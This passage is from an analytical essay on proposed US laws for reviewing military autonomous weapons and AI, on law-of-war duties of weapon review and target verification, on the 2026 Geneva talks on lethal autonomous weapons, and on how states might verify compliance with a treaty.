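The bill keeps the directive's two-stage review but changes who conducts it, when it starts and how long the result lasts.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves at first | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for research |
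| Who approves fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Under secretary for research, after consulting the vice chairman |
| How long approval lasts | Until the system changes substantially | Three years |
| What it covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities" |

A single reviewer can decide faster than three and is easier to hold responsible. But the under secretary for research also oversees much of the Pentagon's technology development, and so has a reason to want new systems to succeed. The under secretary for policy, who has no such stake, would lose the power to refuse approval.

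The first review has nearly the same requirements as the directive's. Before fielding, the under secretary must find that operators have shown they can exercise appropriate judgment, that safeguards are in place, that lawyers have updated their review, and that someone will monitor changes in data and use.

That second list doesn't mention test results. The directive requires officials to determine before fielding that tests have assessed the weapon's performance. The bill instead makes testing a separate duty of DOT&E, the operational test office, and approval doesn't depend on its findings. The test plan from the first review is supposed to establish reliability before fielding, but the under secretary could apparently approve a weapon that DOT&E was still testing. Requiring a signed DOT&E report at the second review would prevent that.

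The under secretary may also "temporarily" waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. This wording sets no time limit on the waiver and may be a drafting error for "no longer than one year".

### Levels of judgment that measure harm

The bill sorts systems by "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase that critics of the directive have long wanted someone to define. But the definitions describe what could go wrong, not what a person must do:

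| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A failure poses little or no risk to life or safety | A failure poses moderate to high risk to life or safety |
| AI capability | Little or no risk from compromised data or operational support | Uses data protected by privacy or health-record law, or a failure would severely affect its mission |

The drone that searches 100 square kilometres for rocket launchers is clearly Level 2, as almost any armed system would be. This classification doesn't determine whether an operator must approve each attack, has ten seconds to veto it or has no part in it after launch. The bill also sets no minimum decision time, such as the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed.

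The bill also ties only one duty to a particular level, a privacy assessment for Level 2 AI capabilities. Weapons at both levels go through the same reviews, although the rigour of testing must reflect the consequences of an unintended attack. Programme managers would therefore gain little by arguing for a lower level, which avoids one weakness of the MIL-STD-882E scheme. But for the same reason, the levels are of little use to testers deciding where to concentrate.

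The scale for AI capabilities has a more serious fault, because it doesn't mention civilian deaths. A program that schedules medical appointments for soldiers would be Level 2 because it holds health records. A recogniser that mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher might still find most launchers, so a programme manager could argue that its errors don't "severely affect" its mission. A reviewer could respond by citing the bill's general instruction to classify systems according to risks to life, including civilian harm, but the detailed definitions favour the manager.

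The bill may not even cover the recogniser if it runs on a headquarters server. The bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence capability", and it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Its references to analysts and planning suggest that the drafters meant to include decision support, but the exemption could be read to exclude some of it, particularly AI agents that act on their own.

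A broad reading would cover too many systems. The Pentagon's general AI platform had more than 60,000 agents in May 2026. If reviewing each one took one person two days, the work would occupy about 180 people full-time for three years, and then the first approvals would expire. Many of those agents do office work, so a finding about the area and duration of attacks would make no sense for them.

### Three years and similar variants

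Because approvals would expire, the Pentagon would have to review weapons it has already approved again. The bill would also require it to review systems that the directive had exempted, treating them as if they had never been deployed, unless one of the bill's own exceptions applied. The bill sets no deadline for clearing this backlog.

If engineers retrain the drone's recogniser every 90 days, they will produce about 12 new versions before the three-year approval expires. The bill treats a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified, but does not define the term or specify who decides whether a variant qualifies. The Pentagon therefore does not have to repeat a full review after every small correction, but small corrections can add up to a large change.

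Suppose the approved version wrongly marks one lorry in 1,000, and each retraining raises the error rate by 10 per cent. Each version is similar to the one before it, but after 12 retrainings the error rate is 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times the original, or about one lorry in 320. On a strict reading the bill prevents this, because a variant must resemble a system that has passed review, not another variant. Reviewers would therefore have to compare each version with the original on the same test images. The bill doesn't require this comparison, or specify whether a variant gets a new three-year period.

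### What the test office would have to do

DOT&E would have to ensure that every covered system works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, whichever route the Pentagon used to buy it. This would include weapons from the fast prototyping routes, most of which the office doesn't oversee now.

Most of the bill's detailed duties, from cyber testing to retesting after changes, come from the directive. The main difference is that the bill would make one independent office responsible for all of them.

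That office has lost most of its staff, and the bill provides no money to rebuild it. If the bill added 300 systems to the office's oversight list, the list would grow from nearly six systems per civilian post to about 16. The office might then have to rely on test reports written by the services that want the weapons.

The bill also restores the word "ensure", which the Pentagon had softened in part of the 2023 directive. But it does not set an acceptable error rate, so the director would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

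### The exceptions

The bill lists ten exceptions. Several cover things the directive also excludes, such as mines, unguided munitions and unarmed platforms. Two others cover supervised weapons used against equipment, either to intercept sudden or massed attacks or to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A Patriot battery intercepting missiles in automatic mode, with an operator watching, would be exempt.

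These exceptions go further than the directive's. Under the directive, a supervised defensive weapon does not need senior review but must still meet the testing rules. The bill's testing duties apply only to systems that its general policy covers, and the exceptions remove a weapon from that policy. The Patriot would therefore be exempt from the bill's testing requirements as well as its reviews. The directive's rules would still apply, but the Pentagon could change those without Congress.

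The tenth exception covers weapons that no person continuously monitors. To use it, the defence secretary must:

1. complete the bill's normal review of the weapon
2. determine that it is safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives with continuous human supervision
3. notify the congressional defence committees
4. wait 30 days, during which any one of those committees can block the exception by objecting.

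The principle behind the exception is sound, because if a weapon makes fewer wrongful attacks when unsupervised, requiring a supervisor would lead to more deaths. The exception also requires a comparison with the alternative, which most approval rules omit.

Making that comparison would be difficult. Suppose the supervised drone makes a wrongful attack once in 500 trials and the unmonitored drone once in 1,000. Testers would need about 23,500 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The bill doesn't specify how certain the secretary must be, so a much smaller trial or a simulation might be enough.

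Congress's check has weaknesses too. Silence counts as consent, the 30 days include any recess, and the bill doesn't require the secretary to send the committees the test data. A committee's objection might not bind the president, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision without passing a bill.

Once the exception takes effect, the weapon is exempt from the bill's testing duties and review rules, including the three-year limit. The least supervised weapons could therefore have the longest-lasting approvals. Congress could fix this by making the exception expire after a year or whenever engineers change the software.

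Some limits apply to every system, including exempt ones. The secretary may not use AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, or use autonomous weapons for lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". What the second ban prohibits depends on how that phrase is interpreted.

### What the Senate committee added

The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, the committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The contents list of the resulting Senate Bill 4784 includes a section with the same title as the main part of their bill, and another on human oversight of the use of force.

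Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted the language and that the committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then describes what this involves:

- operators can supervise the weapon, and intervene or stop it
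- a fail-safe allows manual control
- operators get enough information to monitor the system
- the system keeps records of target-selection data and logic.

The committee also wants a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records could be the most useful addition. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require them to be detailed enough for a review after an attack and to include what the operators did. Investigators of the Minab strike could have used such records, if the law covered decision support.

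The store of near misses would address a failing from 2003, when nobody systematically recorded the many false missiles that Patriot crews saw. To be useful, it must also record how often crews use each system, because 40 near misses would be alarming in 400 engagements but might not be in 400,000.

Manual control is harder to guarantee. Kelly's bill calls for it when an enemy jams or deceives the autonomous system, but jamming may also cut the radio link that an operator needs to take over. A drone that stops attacking when it loses the link may be safer than one that waits for manual commands. The bill allows for such cases by requiring supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design", and its duties apply to the "maximum extent practicable". These qualifications are sensible for a missile that nobody can recall, but a manufacturer could use them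 to excuse leaving out a feasible control.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the amendment would effectively override President Trump's June memorandum by blocking the removal of people from the targeting chain. A statute would limit how far the Pentagon could loosen its directive, but the amendment's qualifications mean it wouldn't guarantee that a person took part in every attack. Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, voted against the defence bill as a whole because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency.

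### Rival bills and the House version

Other Democrats wanted different limits. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons as well as from launch decisions, according to Liang. The committee adopted only a ban on AI decisions to launch or detonate them. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It also defines the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy as the version in effect on 1 January 2025, so later revisions wouldn't change which version the law refers to. Liang found the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than these proposals and a separate one from Senator Elissa Slotkin.

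According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the House committee's version would instead require the Pentagon to revise the directive within a year and set out procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and stops each use of force. It would also extend the rules to AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development and the choice of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

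The House text more clearly covers programs like Maven, while the Senate text is more specific about what the Pentagon must do. A law combining the House's scope with the Senate's duties would be stronger than either, but it would still need a definition narrow enough to exclude ordinary office software.

### Is a statute better than a directive?

The best argument for a statute is that it would last, whereas any defence secretary can rewrite the directive. Congress already requires the Pentagon to report changes to it, but that requirement doesn't prevent them. Basumallik and colleagues suggest Congress consider putting all or part of the directive into law, possibly while keeping some power to waive it.

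The Senate text leaves that power unclear because, according to Basumallik and colleagues, it doesn't directly address the directive's waiver for urgent military need. The Coons-Reed bill allows a waiver only for the updated legal review. Under ordinary legal principles, the Pentagon can't use its own directive to waive a statutory duty, so the bill might end the broader waiver. Congress should state in the text whether that waiver survives before a commander needs a weapon urgently.

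Liang sees much of the Senate text as an endorsement of what the Pentagon already does. The bill would codify the existing review, accept lethal autonomous weapons and encourage the department to use more AI. Liang is largely right about the standards a weapon must meet. The expiry dates, the wider role for DOT&E, and the records and incident reports would be changes, but they would need staff and money to work.

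Others worry about delay. Today a team can build and try out a prototype without senior review. If a small drone takes eight weeks to prototype and the new first review takes 12, the team would spend longer waiting for permission than building. Reviewers would also have little test evidence at that stage. A short check for early prototypes, with the full review before formal development, would avoid most of the delay. The sponsors accept the need for speed but argue in their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), that it "must be matched with care".

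Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, supports oversight by Congress but expects it to be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as AI improves. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a more prescriptive law could be set to expire after one or two years, forcing Congress to reconsider it. That would keep the rules current, but the law could then expire before its first three-year approvals did.

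### The compromise bill

In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the full House had passed with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress (2026) urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

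The compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, is dated 8 December 2026. It includes a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, possibly in response to the removal of those reports from the office's website. It is unconfirmed whether the text also includes the Senate's sections on autonomous weapons or the House's order to revise the directive. The accompanying joint explanatory statement should show what the negotiators kept and dropped. Both chambers must pass the compromise and the president must sign it before it becomes law.

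## What the law of war and the United Nations talks require

The Coons-Reed bill would bind only the United States. The nearest thing to a worldwide rule is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. Its Article 36 requires a state to determine whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, a check known as a weapon review. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

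More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Australia, Russia and China, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that the duty to verify targets is also part of customary international law, so it binds states outside the treaty too. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 is also customary law, although the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons.

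The duty to verify a target continues until the attack begins. Under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting something on an approved target list doesn't complete verification, and the American manual puts checking the accuracy and reliability of the information first among the feasible precautions. The old record of the Minab school shows why these checks matter. However, the duty requires effort rather than a correct result, so a mistaken strike doesn't by itself prove a breach.

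### Reviewing a weapon that learns

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state reviews the weapon itself and doesn't have to publish the result. A lawyer can review a rifle largely from what its bullets do. For the drone that searches 100 square kilometres for rocket launchers, the answer depends on what its software recognises, so the lawyer needs to see engineering evidence:

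- the operating envelope in which commanders intend to use the drone
- how often it wrongly marks civilian objects there, with separate figures for those the law specially protects
- where the training images came from and what they leave out
- the confidence score at which the drone attacks, and what it does below that score
- what engineers may change without a new review.

The separate figures matter because an update can lower the overall error rate and still make the drone less lawful. Suppose testers show it 9,900 ordinary civilian vehicles and 100 ambulances. The old software wrongly marks 99 ordinary vehicles and one ambulance as targets, for a total of 100 errors. The new software wrongly marks 69 ordinary vehicles and ten ambulances, for a total of 79. The update cuts total errors by 21 per cent, but a lawyer should notice that it marks ten times as many ambulances for attack.

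The confidence score matters because the protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian, and it has a similar rule for places such as homes and schools. Sari thinks software can apply these rules by holding fire below a set score, provided a reasonable commander would accept that threshold. The legal scholar Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, reads words such as "doubt" as referring to human thought, which would let a state insist that people make those judgments.

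Article 36 doesn't specify when a changed weapon becomes a new one. A sensible test is whether the change could alter the legal conclusion. Adding a target type or lowering the required confidence score would meet that test, but improving the battery wouldn't. Retraining might, so the lawyer needs to compare how the old and new versions perform on the same images before deciding. A weapon that adjusts its own target profiles in use is harder to review because nobody submits the change. Sari warns that such a weapon blurs the line between applying a person's legal decision and making a new one. Reviewers could prohibit that kind of learning or approve it only within tested limits.

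Australia has published more about its procedures than most states. It described its Article 36 reviews in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, and a year later presented a "system of control" that runs from design and testing to evaluation after use. Outsiders can't tell from a published procedure how strictly a state applies it.

### Verifying a target that the weapon selects

A person who chooses a target and then launches a missile at it can verify the target before launch. Sari asks what happens when the weapon chooses the target. Article 57 applies to the particular object about to be hit, not to a class of objects. Even if rocket launchers are known to be military, the object in the camera's view could be a lorry.

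Sari divides target verification into four tasks. For the drone, they might fall like this:

| Task | Who does it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Staff before launch, then the drone's sensors | What the sensors can pick up at night, in rain and under nets |
| Assess its reliability | Staff set the confidence score and the drone applies it | How often objects above that score really are launchers |
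| Decide legal status | Lawyers and commanders, for launchers as a class | The legal review |
| Confirm the individual object | The drone | Error rates on lorries, wrecks and decoys |

People can't do the last task before launch, because they don't yet know which object the drone will find. Sari concludes that people can't complete target verification at the time they activate an autonomous weapon.

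The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, disagrees. It accepts that machines can do technical tasks but holds that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make that decision beforehand for every strike the weapon might carry out, across its whole area and period of operation. Sari replies that this would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because people can't assess an object that nobody has found. Some scholars accept that conclusion. Because the ICRC doesn't, Sari thinks it must give up the claim that machines can never perform any part of a legal assessment.

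Sari is right that people can't confirm an unknown object in advance. But the ICRC's approach becomes more practical if commanders choose the area carefully. Suppose there are five launchers in the search area. At a loose setting, the drone marks 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of lorries. At a strict setting, it marks 70 per cent of launchers and 0.1 per cent of lorries. The share of marked objects that are launchers would be:

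| Setting | With 200 lorries in the area | With 2,000 lorries in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 2) ≈ 69% | 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 20) ≈ 18% |
| Strict | 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 0.2) ≈ 95% | 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 2) ≈ 64% |

Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. With the same software, the loose setting would meet that standard on average among 200 lorries but fall far short among 2,000. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", which has no agreed percentage but presumably means more than 64%. Sari thinks looking for a fixed threshold is misguided, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Even so, the commander can't choose a defensible setting without knowing roughly how many lorries are in the area. Counting them is part of verifying the target, and people can do it before launch.

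A person could also check the drone's choice. Sari thinks the duty to do everything feasible requires this check, other things being equal, if the drone can send a picture to an operator who would catch most of its errors and the delay is tolerable. If the launcher is about to fire and waiting might destroy the military advantage, Sari would allow the drone to do all the remaining verification, provided it is accurate enough and the benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

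The word "feasible" is the weak point, because an army that buys drones without a video link can later argue, truthfully, that no human check was feasible. Sari cites Kimberley Trapp's argument that states must develop the means of gathering information that their resources allow. If Trapp is right, the lawyer reviewing the drone should ask why it has no video link.

A similar problem arises with proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can make that comparison until the drone has found a particular launcher, perhaps beside a bus. The drone could refer the decision to a person, which takes time, or make it automatically, which Sari thinks present AI can't do well enough. It could also break off whenever civilians are nearby. That would make it less useful but much easier to assure, since testers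 would only have to measure how often it fails to detect people.

### The Geneva negotiating text

The main talks on a new treaty take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument" but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair developed these elements in a series of drafts called the rolling text.

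The June 2026 draft, as Sari describes it, had two tiers. The first prohibited certain autonomous weapons, largely restating existing law, which already bans weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military target. The second regulated all the others:

| Subject | June 2026 draft | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Forces must use the weapons only in accordance with the law of war | How to show that they can |
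| Human control | Human judgment and control are needed, but not constant direct control | Which tasks a person must do |
| Legal assessment | The chain of command must ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human" | Whether that person must assess each target |
| Predictability | Critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | How predictable is adequate |
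| Responsibility | It can't pass to machines | Who answers for a fault in the software |

Under the June wording, the right amount of human control would depend on the setting and the weapon. Several delegations objected that this standard, which resembles the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", was too vague. It sets no acceptable error rate, so a tester given only the June wording couldn't fail the rocket-launcher drone for making one error in 100 or pass it for making one in 10,000.

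Limits on place and time would be easier to test, and a run-time monitor can enforce them. The expert group had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report doesn't fully reflect the progress made but is still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

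### Where the weapon ends and the network begins

The September report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that, "operating together", can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the change could matter a great deal, although the chair said the meaning was the same.

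Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station isn't functionally integrated with it, but the two might well be "operating together". In a network like NGC2, the sensor that finds a target and the program that checks it can change from one strike to the next, so the exact combination that forms the weapon may be unknown until it attacks. A literal reading of the new wording might make an ordinary surveillance radar part of a weapon that needs an Article 36 review.

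The broad reading has a clear advantage for assurance because a review would cover the whole chain. But a lawyer can't review every combination. If a network has ten sensors, five analysis programs and four weapons, there are already 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 ways to pick one of each. A state could make the task manageable by approving a list of combinations and having the network block the rest.

The draft text mostly excludes decision-support systems. An August 2024 draft also covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the chair dropped the phrase that November. A June 2026 clause also excluded weapons when people determine the specific target or group of targets. Lavender would probably be excluded on both grounds, no matter how briefly officers checked its choices. Article 57 still applies to every strike that relied on it.

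### The November 2026 review conference

Support for a treaty had been growing. By September, more than 70 states backed the expert group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

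*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over a week of talks. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, all the key words were in brackets because states disputed them. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

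The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Any state can still block that step.

The main positions are some way apart:

- **The Red Cross.** ICRC (2026) called for negotiations in 2027, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a limit to objects that are military "by nature". A tank qualifies, but a house that soldiers are using doesn't.
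- **The United States.** It has long argued that existing law is adequate and preferred non-binding measures. In 2022 it joined five allies in proposing principles and good practices. Løvold reports that it and Russia both worked to weaken the November text.
- **Russia.** It blocked the conference's agenda on the first day and refused the word "negotiate" on the last. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.
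- **China.** In a 2022 paper it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by several features together, including that nobody can stop them once launched. Adding an abort button could therefore take a weapon outside the ban.
- **The treaty states.** They want binding prohibitions and restrictions, and many would have started from the existing draft.

The ICRC's limit would do the most to make testing easier. Software can learn to recognize a tank, but a camera may not show any difference between a family's house and one full of soldiers. The limit would also rule out some lawful targets, which helps explain why the major powers resist it.

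The United States and Russia have less power in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 2025 its disarmament committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with both countries opposed. Such resolutions aren't binding. Løvold thinks states that are serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it wouldn't bind states that stayed out, probably including those with the most advanced weapons.

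### Could one state check another?

Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell whether a drone needs human permission to fire. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out that a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be fairly easy to verify, since such vehicles have no room for people. A ban that still allowed remote control would be much harder to verify, because switching a vehicle to full autonomy might only require changing a software setting. They consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that no such setting exists.

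They propose checking individual attacks afterwards instead. Their treaty would require a person to choose every target, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells. It would work like this:

1. The operator selects a target and orders the attack. The state stores a record of what the operator saw and did, with codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
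2. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is public, turns the record into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash. The box stores the hash with the time of the order.
3. It sends both to a second box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes and check the boxes.
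5. After a suspicious attack, the organisation asks for the original record. The record must match its hash, and the order must come before the shot.

The state keeps its videos and tactics secret unless there is an inquiry, and it can't secretly alter the records afterwards. The records would also show how long the operator looked at the target, so an inquiry could find that a check lasted only 20 seconds or never happened.

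The collected codes include times, so an enemy who stole them could still work out how often a force attacked and when, although Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would learn nothing useful. Collecting the codes months later would reduce this danger but would also slow inquiries.

A hash also can't prove that the original record was true. A state could stage an operator's approval or keep some drones off the register. If a state had registered 1,000 drones and tampered with the boxes on 20, inspecting 50 at random would give about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. However, inspecting a sample from the register would not find unregistered drones. Gubrud and Altmann expect that a large secret programme would need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal. But testing is easier to conceal when engineers can do much of it in simulation, or under the cover of a permitted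 weapon with similar software.

One-way attack drones pose a practical problem because their onboard recorders are destroyed with them. The recorder on the console would still show that someone gave an order, but not that the drone waited for that order before attacking.

The proposal also fits a ban better than it fits the Geneva text, because a glass box can show that a person ordered an attack but not that a weapon acting alone is "adequately predictable". Showing that would take test results that states guard closely. Küsters and Conradie argued in a 2026 cep paper for commitments that states can verify. Such commitments would have to concern things that outsiders can observe without learning how to defeat the weapon.

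States could invite foreign observers to watch a drone respond to ambulances, surrendering soldiers and the edge of its permitted area. The observers would also need assurance that the fielded drones ran the same software. Inspectors could store a hash of the tested version and compare it with the hash of the software on randomly chosen drones, without reading the code. But if engineers retrained the software every 90 days, each new version would have a different hash. The state would then have to declare each update and repeat the demonstration, or ask its rivals to trust that the new version behaved like the old one.
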